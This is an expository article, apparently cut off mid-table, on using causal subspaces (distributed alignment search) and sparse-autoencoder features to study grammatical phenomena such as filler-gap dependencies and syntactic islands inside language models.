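# Causal Subspaces and Sparse-Autoencoder Features as Units of Linguistic Analysis in Language Models

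## Minimal pairs, activation vectors and the search for a unit

People readily accept the English sentence "I know what she looked down and saw", but "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong, even though its intended meaning is easy to work out. Language models are neural networks that learn from large bodies of text to predict what comes next. Boguraev and Mahowald found in *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) that these models distinguish the two sentences much as people do, although no one programs the rule into them. The source of the difference lies somewhere in the numbers that a model computes as it processes each sentence. A researcher who wants to describe it must first decide what to look for.

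The two main candidates for a unit of analysis in work on grammar in language models are causal subspaces and sparse-autoencoder features. A causal subspace is a direction that researchers train on labelled pairs of sentences. A sparse-autoencoder feature is an entry in a large dictionary that a separate network learns without labels. A causal subspace gives every word a value on a continuous scale, whereas a sparse-autoencoder feature is zero on most text. This difference matters to linguists because they often disagree about whether a grammatical contrast comes in degrees.

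### Fillers, gaps and islands

In "I know what she smiled at", the listener understands "what" as the object of "at", although nothing follows the preposition. Linguists call "what" the filler, the empty position the gap, and the link between them a filler-gap dependency. If "that" replaces "what", an object must fill the gap, as in "I know that she smiled at it". Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024) explain in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* that neither a filler nor a gap can occur without the other. Many words may stand between the two, so a model that predicts the end of the sentence correctly must retain some information about "what" across all of them.

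Phrases that block the dependency are called syntactic islands, which the linguist John Ross described in 1967. Under one of his constraints, a word such as "what" may not move out of only one of two phrases joined by "and". "Hates art and loves" is an island of this kind because the gap belongs only to "loves". "Looked down and saw" has the same outward form, so the constraint should rule it out too, yet it allows the gap. In 2025, Fergus and colleagues collected human ratings for 46 coordinated verb phrases and found that acceptability varied along a range, without a clear division between good and bad. Coordinated verb phrases that readily allow the gap are called extractable, and those that do not are called unextractable.

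Studies of such contrasts rely on minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the property under study. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a collection of 29 grammatical tasks for testing interpretability methods, uses pairs such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators". The next word should be "is" after the first and "are" after the second. Only the number of the subject changes, while the distracting plural "senators" stays the same, so any change in the prediction must come from the subject.

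The pair about art and looking down is less closely matched. Both verbs change, as do the words between them, and "hates" takes an object while "looked" does not. A method trained on pairs like this could pick up any of these differences that accompany extractability. Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge they cannot rule out that surface properties such as transitivity (whether the verb takes an object) account for part of what their method finds.

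### What a model computes for each word

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) give the example "The man I saw yesterday", which becomes five tokens in Pythia-70m, a small model whose internals researchers can inspect. The model's vocabulary has 50,304 tokens. Common words get their own token, while rarer words are split into pieces that may not match grammatical units. For example, "uphold" is a single token, but "upholds" is split into "up" and "holds".

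The model then looks up a list of 512 numbers for each token and passes the lists through six layers. Each layer adds two further lists to the one already there. The attention part of the layer brings in information from the same token and earlier ones, and it is the only place where information crosses from one token to another. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. For one token at layer *l*, the update is

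r(*l*) = r(*l* − 1) + attention output + feed-forward output.

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

An activation vector is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Researchers may record it from the residual stream or from one of the two parts that feed into it, and the choice can affect what they find. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts describe the residual stream as a bottleneck because a fact about the input can affect the output only if it is present in the residual stream of at least one token at every layer. This property makes the search for a unit feasible.

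In the opening sentences, a full stop is a likely next token after "looked down and saw". After "hates art and loves", a model that follows the island constraint should give more probability to a word such as "the", which would begin an object and fill the gap. By the last layer, the vectors at "saw" and "loves" must differ in whatever way produces these predictions. But they also differ because the words differ, and nothing in the vectors marks which part of the difference matters for extraction.

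### Why single neurons are poor units

The simplest unit would be one number from the list. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe an ideal image classifier in which one neuron would respond only to the colour red and another only to a left-facing curve. (Strictly, a neuron is a value that comes out of the nonlinear step inside a feed-forward block. The other entries in a vector are called dimensions.) Actual neurons are seldom this selective. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite a study of an image classifier in which one neuron responded to both lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

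Part of the explanation is that a network can spread a concept over many positions. In an example from Solinsky and Pakhomov, a system with three numbers represents "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). A change of coordinates turns these into (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1). If the system performs only linear operations, its outward behaviour stays exactly the same, but no position means anything on its own any more. The nonlinear step in the feed-forward block pushes concepts towards individual neurons to some extent, but the residual stream is a sum and has no comparable step to tie a concept to a position.

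The other explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that models represent more features than they have dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so any further direction must overlap with some of these. For example, three features can share a flat plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If only feature A is present, at strength 1, a reading along A gives 1 and readings along B and C give −0.5 each. Setting negative readings to zero recovers the right answer. If A and B are both present, however, each reads 0.5, half its true strength. The arrangement therefore works well when features rarely occur together, as is the case for most properties of text. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features a model can both represent and read out may grow exponentially with the number of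 dimensions.

Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove that superposition occurs, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states explicitly. The change of coordinates above produces them without any crowding. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore defines superposition by the directions of features, without reference to neurons.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred feed-forward neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement, and that neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do. These results are evidence against dismissing neurons altogether, but they do not show that a single neuron represents a single grammatical concept, since the control is spread across about a hundred of them.

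### Directions, projection and the linear assumption

A concept may lie along one direction even if it does not sit at one position. A direction is a list with as many numbers as the activation vector, scaled to length one. Projecting a vector onto a direction means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, which gives the vector's coordinate along that direction. In an example with two numbers instead of 512, projecting (3, 1) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Projecting (−1, 4) gives −0.6 + 3.2, which is also 2.6. The two vectors are far apart but have the same coordinate because they differ only at right angles to the direction, and projection ignores such differences. Every activation vector has a coordinate along every direction, whether or not the direction means anything.

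The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that concepts correspond to directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formulates it as the claim that an activation vector is the sum of one vector for each concept present. In word vectors, for example, subtracting "Spain" from "Madrid" and adding "France" gives a result close to "Paris", as though the subtraction had isolated a direction for "capital of". If the assumption holds for a property, the coordinate along its direction should rise as the property becomes stronger.

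Researchers have not settled how far the linear representation hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and two days can share a coordinate along any line through it. The weak version is hard to refute, and many studies adopt it as a working assumption without testing it.

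The result also depends on how the researcher defines the property. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers could predict from the model's activations whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when they predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linguist who looks for "extractable" may likewise be using a category that only approximates the one the model has learned.

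### Detecting information and showing that the model uses it

The Othello classifiers are probes, simple classifiers that researchers train to predict a label from activation vectors. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain information about the label. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, this is only a correlation and doesn't show that the model uses the information to make its predictions. Solinsky and Pakhomov met this problem in Pythia-70m, where only some of the features that mark plural nouns affect the verb.

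To show that the model uses information in an activation vector, the researcher has to intervene by altering the vector while the model runs and observing whether the prediction changes. Lee and colleagues report a proof that the direction for measuring a concept and the direction for changing it coincide under a suitable definition of angle and length. The proof covers only the model's last layer, so researchers need separate evidence for measurement and intervention at earlier layers.

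### Three kinds of opposition

After finding a direction, we still need to determine what kind of contrast it captures. Linguists have terms for kinds of contrast from the study of speech sounds. The Russian linguist Nikolai Trubetzkoy (1890–1938) classified contrasts by the relation between their members. *Week 2* (Heinz, 2012), a set of phonology course notes, gives short definitions.

In a privative opposition, one member has a property that the other lacks. The sound *b* has voicing, a vibration of the vocal cords, and *p* does not. In a gradual opposition, the members have different degrees of one property. The vowels *u* and *o*, for example, differ in how far the mouth opens. In an equipollent opposition, each member has a different property, and the two properties are not degrees of one scale. *P* and *t* differ in place of articulation, since *p* is made with the lips and *t* with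 the tongue.

The same pair of forms can often be analyzed in more than one way. English singular and plural would be equipollent in a model that marked each with its own signal, and privative in a model that marked only the plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov argue for the privative analysis in the models they studied. Extractability looks more like a gradual opposition, judging by the human ratings. In either case the classification should be a finding about the model, so the choice of unit needs care, because a tool that can only detect presence or absence will make any contrast look privative.

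### The two candidates

A causal subspace is the direction that distributed alignment search (DAS) learns from labelled minimal pairs. DAS looks for the direction along which swapping values between two sentences changes the model's prediction to match the swapped values. Every activation vector has a coordinate along this direction, which can take any value, positive or negative.

A sparse-autoencoder (SAE) feature is one entry in a large dictionary. A separate network learns this dictionary without labels, by training to reconstruct each activation vector from a few entries. A feature's strength is zero on most tokens and positive on the rest.

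The two differ in whether they use labels, what they are trained to do and whether they have a threshold below which the value is zero. Labels also affect the choice of text. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts trained on 400 template-based examples for each task, while Solinsky and Pakhomov trained their autoencoders for Pythia-70m on a general collection of web pages. Alongside DAS, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts tested two older techniques which show that the three properties can vary separately: the linear probe and the first principal component, the direction along which a set of vectors varies most.

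| Unit | Labels | Goal of training | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal subspace | Yes | Change the model's output | No |
| SAE feature | No | Rebuild the vector from a few entries | Yes |
| Linear probe | Yes | Tell two classes apart | No |
| First principal component | No | Capture the most variation | No |

Boguraev and Mahowald contrast their gradable features, which come from supervised training, with unsupervised features that range from "activated" to "not activated". This description is accurate for the methods they compare, but a feature can be gradable without labels. Principal component analysis uses no labels and still gives every vector a graded coordinate. Its objective is also close to that of a sparse autoencoder, since the first principal component is the best single direction for reconstructing the vectors around their average. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it has no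 threshold and no pressure to use only a few entries of a large dictionary.

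## How a causal subspace is trained and tested

Distributed alignment search (DAS) searches for a direction by training it. The researcher repeatedly swaps values between two sentences and adjusts the direction based on how the swap affects the prediction.

### One intervention, step by step

Suppose the base sentence is "I know that the man liked" and the source is "I know who the man liked". The model should predict an object such as "him" after the base and a full stop after the source. The researcher first chooses a site, a layer and token at which to intervene, such as the residual stream after the third layer at "liked". Base and source sometimes split into different numbers of tokens, so *CausalGym* (Arora et al.) matches them by slots in the sentence template and intervenes at the last token of a slot.

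The model processes both sentences, and the researcher records the activation vector at the site each time. Call the base's vector *b*, the source's vector *s*, and the direction *a*, which has length one. The model then processes the base again, but at the site the researcher replaces *b* with

*b* + ((*s* − *b*)·*a*)*a*.

The dot stands for projection, so (*s* − *b*)·*a* is the source's coordinate along *a* minus the base's. Adding that multiple of *a* to the base gives it the source's coordinate along *a* and leaves its components at right angles to *a* unchanged.

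For example, in two dimensions, let the base vector be *b* = (1, 2), the source vector *s* = (4, 0) and the direction *a* = (0.8, −0.6). The base's coordinate along *a* is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and the source's is 3.2. The difference is 3.6, and adding 3.6*a* = (2.88, −2.16) to *b* gives (3.88, −0.16). The new vector's coordinate along *a* is 3.2, which matches the source. Its coordinate along the perpendicular direction (0.6, 0.8) is still 2.2, the same as the base's. Replacing the whole vector with the source's would have changed that value to 2.4.

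Reversing *a* to (−0.8, 0.6) produces the same new vector. DAS therefore finds an axis but does not determine which end is positive, and the researcher must use examples to work that out.

Training begins with a random *a*, and at first the swap hardly affects the prediction. The loss is the cross-entropy on the source's next token, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the altered model assigns to the full stop. The loss is 2.3 when *p* is 0.1 and falls to 0.1 when *p* is 0.9. Gradient descent reduces this loss over many pairs by changing only the entries of *a*, of which there are 512 in Pythia-70m, while the language model's weights stay frozen.

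### The odds score

To measure the result, Arora and colleagues compare the model's preference between the two candidate tokens before and after the intervention. For the pair above,

odds score = log [ *p*(him) / *p*(.) × *p*′(.) / *p*′(him) ],

where *p* is the model's probability after the unaltered base and *p*′ is its probability after the intervention. Suppose the model first gives "him" 0.30 and the full stop 0.03, a ratio of ten to one. After the swap it gives "him" 0.05 and the full stop 0.20, a ratio of four to one the other way. The score is log 40, or about 3.7. An intervention without any effect scores zero.

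A positive score on sentences outside the training set shows that the direction does more than correlate with the grammatical property, since changing the coordinate changed the output. However, the score can be positive even when the prediction does not flip. If the swap had moved the probabilities only to 0.15 and 0.06, "him" would still be the more likely of the two, yet the score would be log 4, or about 1.4. Some studies therefore report interchange intervention accuracy instead, the percentage of swaps after which the model makes the intended prediction.

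### The first results with DAS

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced DAS because earlier interventions swapped whole neurons and so assumed that each neuron belongs to one concept. They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "P and Q" using two hidden units. Its first layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes P with Q. If the base input is "false, true" and the source is "true, true", replacing the base's value of P with the source's should make the answer true. Swapping the first hidden unit leaves the answer false, because that unit contains only part of P. If the researcher undoes the rotation before the swap and restores it afterwards, the answer becomes true.

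Geiger and colleagues then applied DAS to two trained networks. The first received four items and had to judge whether the first pair and the last pair either both matched or both differed. DAS found subspaces for "the first two match" and "the last two match" with 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy. The second was a language model that judged whether one sentence entails another that differs by a single word, such as "mammal" in place of "dog". DAS again reached 100 per cent, for a subspace that seemed to represent entailment between the two words.

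Closer analysis showed that the subspace for entailment could be split into one part that identified the first word and another that identified the second, but the subspaces for matching items could not be split this way. In the entailment case, the model had stored the two words but had not yet computed the relation between them. A subspace can therefore give perfect control over the output and still be mislabeled. A linguist who finds a subspace for "extractable" has the same reason to check whether it consists of information about the individual verbs.

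### Probes, averages and CausalGym

The intervention can use any direction of length one as *a*, including one that a researcher found without looking at the model's output. A linear probe computes *a*·*x* plus a constant from an activation vector *x* and converts the result into a probability for each class, such as singular and plural subjects. Difference-in-means needs no gradient descent. The researcher averages the activation vectors separately for singular and plural subjects, then subtracts one average from the other.

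Both methods search for a difference between two sets of vectors, whether or not later layers respond to it. DAS searches for a direction that changes the prediction. Its main advantage is that it can exclude an obvious difference that the model doesn't use, but its training uses the same output that researchers later use to evaluate it.

*CausalGym* compared DAS, probes and difference-in-means in nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Arora and colleagues trained each method on every task, at every layer and in every slot of the template, and tested it on 100 new examples per task. They took the result from the best slot in each layer and averaged these results over layers and tasks. They also included the first principal component, *k*-means clustering, linear discriminant analysis (which adjusts the difference in means for the spread within each class) and a random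 direction.

DAS had the highest odds score at every model size, usually about three times the score of the second-place probe. A random direction had almost no effect, because it captures very little of the difference between two vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

| Method | Odds score, 14M | Odds score, 1B | Odds score, 6.9B | Selectivity, 14M | Selectivity, 1B | Selectivity, 6.9B |
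|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 3.94 | 10.74 | 9.95 | 1.84 | 3.34 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 1.16 | 3.66 | 3.42 | 1.38 | 4.24 | 3.79 |
| Difference-in-means | 1.04 | 3.17 | 2.91 | 1.24 | 3.09 | 2.85 |
| *k*-means | 0.50 | 2.13 | 1.87 | 0.55 | 1.85 | 1.54 |
| First principal component | 0.48 | 2.07 | 1.81 | 0.54 | 1.78 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
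| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

### Control tasks

The selectivity columns show a different pattern. An earlier study had found that a variant of DAS works to a considerable extent even on a model with random weights. Arora and colleagues suspected that DAS is flexible enough to produce effects for which the model has no mechanism, so they built a control task that replaced the correct next tokens with arbitrary ones but kept the input sentences and their division into two classes. In the gender agreement task, for instance, "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". Nothing in English links the gender of a noun to "dog" or "give", so any success on the control task comes from the flexibility of the method.

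Selectivity is the odds score on the real task minus the odds score on the control task. It can exceed the odds score because the control score is sometimes negative. Probes are more selective than DAS in models with at least 160 million parameters, and difference-in-means is more selective than DAS in models with at least 1.4 billion. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of the advantage of DAS comes from its access to the model's output during training.

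A simplified case shows how this can happen. Let *d* be the difference *s* − *b*, and let *w* be the direction in which moving the activation vector favours the source's token over the base's. If the later layers respond linearly, a swap along *a* changes the log-odds by (*d*·*a*)(*w*·*a*). The first factor is large if *a* separates the two sentences, and the second is large if *a* affects the output. Their product is greatest when *a* points halfway between *d* and *w*. If θ is the angle between *d* and *w*, the effect is then (1 + cos θ)/2 times what it would be if *d* and *w* pointed the same way. Difference-in-means uses the direction of *d* alone, so its effect is only cos θ times that amount.

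At an angle of 60 degrees, DAS achieves 0.75 and difference-in-means 0.5. With arbitrary labels, *w* is unrelated to *d*, so the angle is about 90 degrees. Difference-in-means then achieves 0, but DAS achieves 0.5 because it can combine a direction that separates the sentences with another that promotes "give". Subtracting these scores from the first two gives a selectivity of 0.25 for DAS and 0.5 for difference-in-means. The larger Pythia models show the same reversal, even though language models are not linear.

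The control task thus rules out the possibility, which the odds score leaves open, that DAS built the link between input and output during training. A high control score means that the size of the odds score is poor evidence by itself, but it doesn't prove that the direction for the real task is an artefact.

*CausalGym* also examines how Pythia-1b learns filler-gap dependencies during training. Arora and colleagues used sentences such as "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of", where no object can follow the final "of". After 2,000 training steps, interventions had an effect at the filler, at the following "the" and at the final word. An effect at the main verb appeared only after step 10,000. Arora and colleagues infer that the model learns the dependency in stages, first moving information directly from the filler to the end and later passing it through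 intermediate positions. The same caution applies here, because DAS found some effect even before the model had learned anything. The changes between checkpoints are therefore more informative than an effect at any one of them.

### Transfer across filler-gap constructions

Many theories of syntax hold that questions, relative clauses and several other constructions link a filler to a gap in the same way, though they look different. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested this idea in Pythia models in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*. They trained a direction on some constructions and used it to intervene in others. If a direction trained on questions also creates a gap in a cleft such as "It was the boy that the man liked", the model presumably processes the two similarly.

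They used seven constructions. The last column shows how often each occurs in a collection of 16,622 English sentences from the web.

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap | Expected next token | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded question ("know") | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked | . / him | 308, with "wonder" |
| Embedded question ("wonder") | I wonder who the man liked | I wonder if the man liked | . / him | 308, with "know" |
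| Main-clause question | Who did the man like | Did the man like | ? / him | 82 |
| Restrictive relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked | was / him | 504 |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked | . / the boy | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked | was / it | 6 |
| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked | . / the boy | 6 |

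Each construction had four templates, which varied the filler (animate "who" or inanimate "what") and the number of clauses between filler and gap (one or two). Each training set contained 200 sentences and their minimal-pair partners. Test sets for Pythia-1.4b, the main model, contained 400 sentences that did not occur in training. Boguraev and colleagues trained a separate direction for every layer and for every position from the filler onwards, and reported the best layer's score at each position. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable with those in *CausalGym*, which average over layers.

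Two controls tested for simpler explanations. The first was subject-verb agreement, as in "The boys that the man liked are", where "are" also depends on a distant word but predicting it doesn't involve the relevant kind of gap. The second contrasted verbs that take an object with verbs that don't, as in "some man liked" and "some man ran". The next tokens are again "him" and a full stop, but there is no filler. A direction that only favoured full stops over pronouns would transfer to this control.

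In the main experiment, Boguraev and colleagues left out one construction, trained on the rest and tested on all the constructions. In the single-clause sentences, the filler-gap constructions scored significantly higher than both controls at every position, whether or not they had appeared in training. At the verb, a regression gave an average odds score of 9.1, with no significant difference between constructions that had appeared in training and those that had not. There was a difference at the filler and the next two positions, so the shared treatment of these constructions seems most complete near the gap.

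Animacy mattered more than expected. At the verb, scores were about 2.1 above the average when the fillers in the training and test sentences matched in animacy, and about 2.1 below it when they differed. Syntactic theories do not usually give animacy a role in these dependencies. Boguraev and colleagues compare the effect to a finding from psycholinguistics that a sentence primes the structure of the next one more strongly if the two share words. Another possibility is that the direction depends partly on the output tokens, since changing "who" to "what" also changes the expected pronoun from "him" to "it".

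In their second experiment, they trained on one construction at a time to find out which constructions yield directions that work on others, and which respond to directions trained on others. Rare constructions tended to respond more, while frequent ones were slightly better sources of directions. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that the model learns separate, robust mechanisms for frequent constructions and reuses them for similar rare ones. Pseudo-clefts fit this account well, since they are rare, resemble questions and respond strongly. Topicalization is equally rare but responds weakly, and relative clauses are the most frequent but their directions have little effect on other constructions. A plausible explanation for both exceptions is that these constructions share few properties with the others, but with only seven constructions it's hard to separate the influence of frequency from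 that of similarity.

The third experiment applied directions from single-clause sentences to sentences such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions were effective up to "nurse", which is unsurprising because the model processes text from left to right and nothing up to that point shows that a second clause will follow. The effect dropped at "said" and gradually recovered towards "liked". Transfer across the clause boundary was weak overall, although most theories treat the dependency as the same in single-clause and multi-clause sentences.

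Boguraev and Mahowald later applied the same method to coordination islands. The transfer results make it credible that filler-gap dependencies share a direction, but all seven constructions came from templates with closely matching slots, and the example sentences reuse the same few nouns and verbs.

### New words and new templates

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, tested whether the directions still work when the vocabulary changes. They kept the same seven constructions but drew on 4,275 words and allowed several fillers and several next tokens per construction, so that DAS could not succeed by learning about "who" or "him" alone. Each construction had 200 training examples, 50 test examples with familiar vocabulary and 50 out-of-distribution examples with entirely different words and a different template. Swapping base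 and source doubled these numbers. DAS learned one direction per site with the training settings from *CausalGym*, 100 updates on four examples each. Like Boguraev and colleagues, Kumon and Yanaka left out one construction at a time. Most of their results come from Pythia-1b.

Kumon and Yanaka compared DAS with activation patching, which requires no training and replaces a component's entire output with its value from the source. Activation patching scores followed the same pattern on familiar and unfamiliar sentences, whereas the DAS directions failed to generalize to the unfamiliar ones. Other learning rates and training lengths gave largely the same result. They conclude that DAS had fitted features of the training sentences instead of the dependency itself. They also note that the earlier change from animate to inanimate fillers was not a strict out-of-distribution test, because some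 of the next tokens overlapped.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because activation patching transfers everything at a site, including the information that DAS has to isolate. At the last token of the last layer, patching must succeed with any vocabulary, because the model's prediction depends only on the vector being replaced. Patching can show where relevant information is, but it doesn't provide a direction along which to read a coordinate. The result therefore counts against particular DAS directions but doesn't provide another graded unit to replace them.

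Activation patching did identify components. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and three of Pythia-1b's heads, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9 (counting from zero), carried much of the effect in all the filler-gap constructions. The same heads stood out in 20 naturally occurring sentences. When Kumon and Yanaka amplified the heads' output, the model generally became more accurate on filler-gap sentences from BLiMP, an independent test of grammatical minimal pairs. They found no comparable set of shared components for words like "any" and "ever", which need a context such as negation or a question. Kumon and Yanaka criticize the method of Boguraev and colleagues, but their evidence supports that group's main conclusion that filler-gap constructions share a mechanism.

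DAS came closer to activation patching when Kumon and Yanaka trained it on the output of a single head. Other studies have also found DAS directions that generalize. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier experiment on a reasoning task in which interchange intervention accuracy stayed around 85 per cent on unfamiliar kinds of input. How well a direction generalizes probably depends on how varied the training data is, and a set of templates with a few hundred examples offers little variety. A DAS result on grammar is hard to interpret without an out-of-distribution test, which takes little compute compared with training.

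### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction can pass an out-of-distribution test and still misrepresent how the model works, which they call an interpretability illusion. For an intervention to work, the value along the direction must differ between base and source and must affect the output. They show that DAS may combine two unrelated parts, each with only one of these properties. The disconnected part differs between the sentences but does not affect the output. The dormant part could affect the output but normally has the same value in both sentences. Swapping the value along their sum uses the difference in the disconnected part to activate the dormant part.

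Their smallest example is a network that returns its input. From an input *x* it computes three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant, meaning it is always 0, so the third alone determines the output. Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. The hidden values are then (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and a swap along the third value gives (1, 0, 5) and the output 5. A swap along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) leaves the third value unchanged and gives (3, 2, 1), but the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. The second swap therefore produces the correct output through a value that the network never uses in normal operation.

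Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The task was to complete sentences that first mention Mary and John together and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the answer is "Mary". Previous research had found that the model represents which name came first and that the feed-forward part of layer 8 contributes almost nothing to this. Makelov and colleagues trained a DAS direction on the 3,072 values inside that part anyway. The model compresses these values into 768 numbers before adding them to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on later computation.

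Makelov and colleagues measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name a swap removes, with values above 100 per cent meaning that the preference reversed. The direction removed 46.7 per cent on new names and templates. Without its disconnected part it removed only 13.5 per cent, and replacing all 3,072 values at once slightly strengthened the preference (−8 per cent). A direction from the residual stream after the same layer removed 140.7 per cent. It removed 127.5 per cent without its disconnected part, and replacing the whole residual stream removed 123.6 per cent. Makelov and colleagues accept this second direction as faithful to the model's computation, so they do not reject DAS as such.

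Wu and colleagues, who include several of the inventors of DAS, dispute both the concept and the evidence. They point out that a good direction may also have a part that doesn't affect later layers. In the small network, the direction along the third value can be split into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the one direction that everybody considers correct.

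This calculation uses the second part at its reduced length of 0.45. The intervention formula requires rescaling it to length one, which gives 5 again. The corresponding part of the suspect direction also gives 5, because the network's output depends on a single direction, so the example cannot show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in the small network, where rotating the hidden values makes the suspect direction play the role of the good one. In a language model, such a rotation would have to mix the feed-forward part with the residual stream. Whether the suspect direction is an illusion depends on whether one considers the boundary between these components meaningful.

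The evidence from GPT-2 is also open to interpretation. The feed-forward direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 74.8 per cent for the direction in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues, who got about 4 and 70 per cent when they repeated the experiment, take this to mean that DAS correctly found almost nothing in the feed-forward part. They add that a shift in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing about half the preference, though the model would behave practically the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a task, so one that removes nearly half the preference matters even if it rarely flips the answer by itself.

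In another experiment, on factual knowledge, Makelov and colleagues made a larger GPT-2 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, training a new DAS direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained on one pair can only learn to return the other fact's answer, and that DAS, like any trained method, needs many examples and a separate test set. The two sides came closer on this point. Atticus Geiger, the first author of the original DAS paper, co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the criticism. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) report that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset.

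The argument about cancelling parts remains unresolved. A feed-forward layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel, and a swap along one of them would then reveal something true about the model. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because they found directions with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. Random weights contain no learned signals to cancel, so this seems a good reason for suspicion.

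For studies of grammar, the practical advice is to train DAS on the residual stream, as *CausalGym* and Boguraev and colleagues did. In GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues found no direction in the residual stream that all later components ignore, so a trained direction there cannot have a fully disconnected part. A milder form of the problem remains, since *CausalGym* also ran its control tasks on the residual stream and DAS still linked grammatical gender to "dog" and "give". In both forms, the trained direction lies halfway between one that distinguishes the sentences and one that changes the output. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of these two directions is optimal when they are at right angles. Replacing the whole vector is a simple check, because in the linear case it changes the log-odds only to the extent that the two directions already align. If a single direction has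 a much larger effect than the whole vector that contains it, part of that effect probably comes from training the direction.

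## How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder that converts each activation vector into feature strengths and a decoder that rebuilds the vector from them. Unlike DAS, it learns without using the model's predictions.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder has a list of weights *e* and a constant *b* for each feature in the dictionary. From an activation vector *x* it computes, for feature *i*,

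encoder value = *e*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ.

An activation function turns this value into the feature's strength *z*ᵢ, which is either zero or positive. The decoder has a direction *d*, of length one, for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds the results:

*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + *c*.

Here *x̂* is the rebuilt vector, *m* is the number of features and *c* is a constant vector that the decoder adds at every token. Features with a strength of zero contribute nothing to the sum.

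In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) treat a feature as a pair of lists. The encoder weights determine the tokens on which the feature is active, and the decoder direction determines what it adds to the rebuilt vector. Setting an active feature to zero inside the model subtracts the feature's strength times its decoder direction from the residual stream.

Training adjusts both lists to reduce the loss

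|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ*S*(*z*).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty on feature activity, weighted by λ. Some designs drop the penalty and limit the number of active features directly. Without any limit, the task would be too easy, because a dictionary with more features than dimensions can rebuild the same vector in countless ways. The limit assumes that any one piece of text contains only a few of the many concepts a whole corpus may contain, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*.

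### One feature at four tokens

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, that is active on comparative adjectives and adverbs. Suppose such a feature has the following encoder values at four tokens.

| Token | Encoder value | Strength with ReLU | Strength with JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
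| the | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| tall | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| more | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
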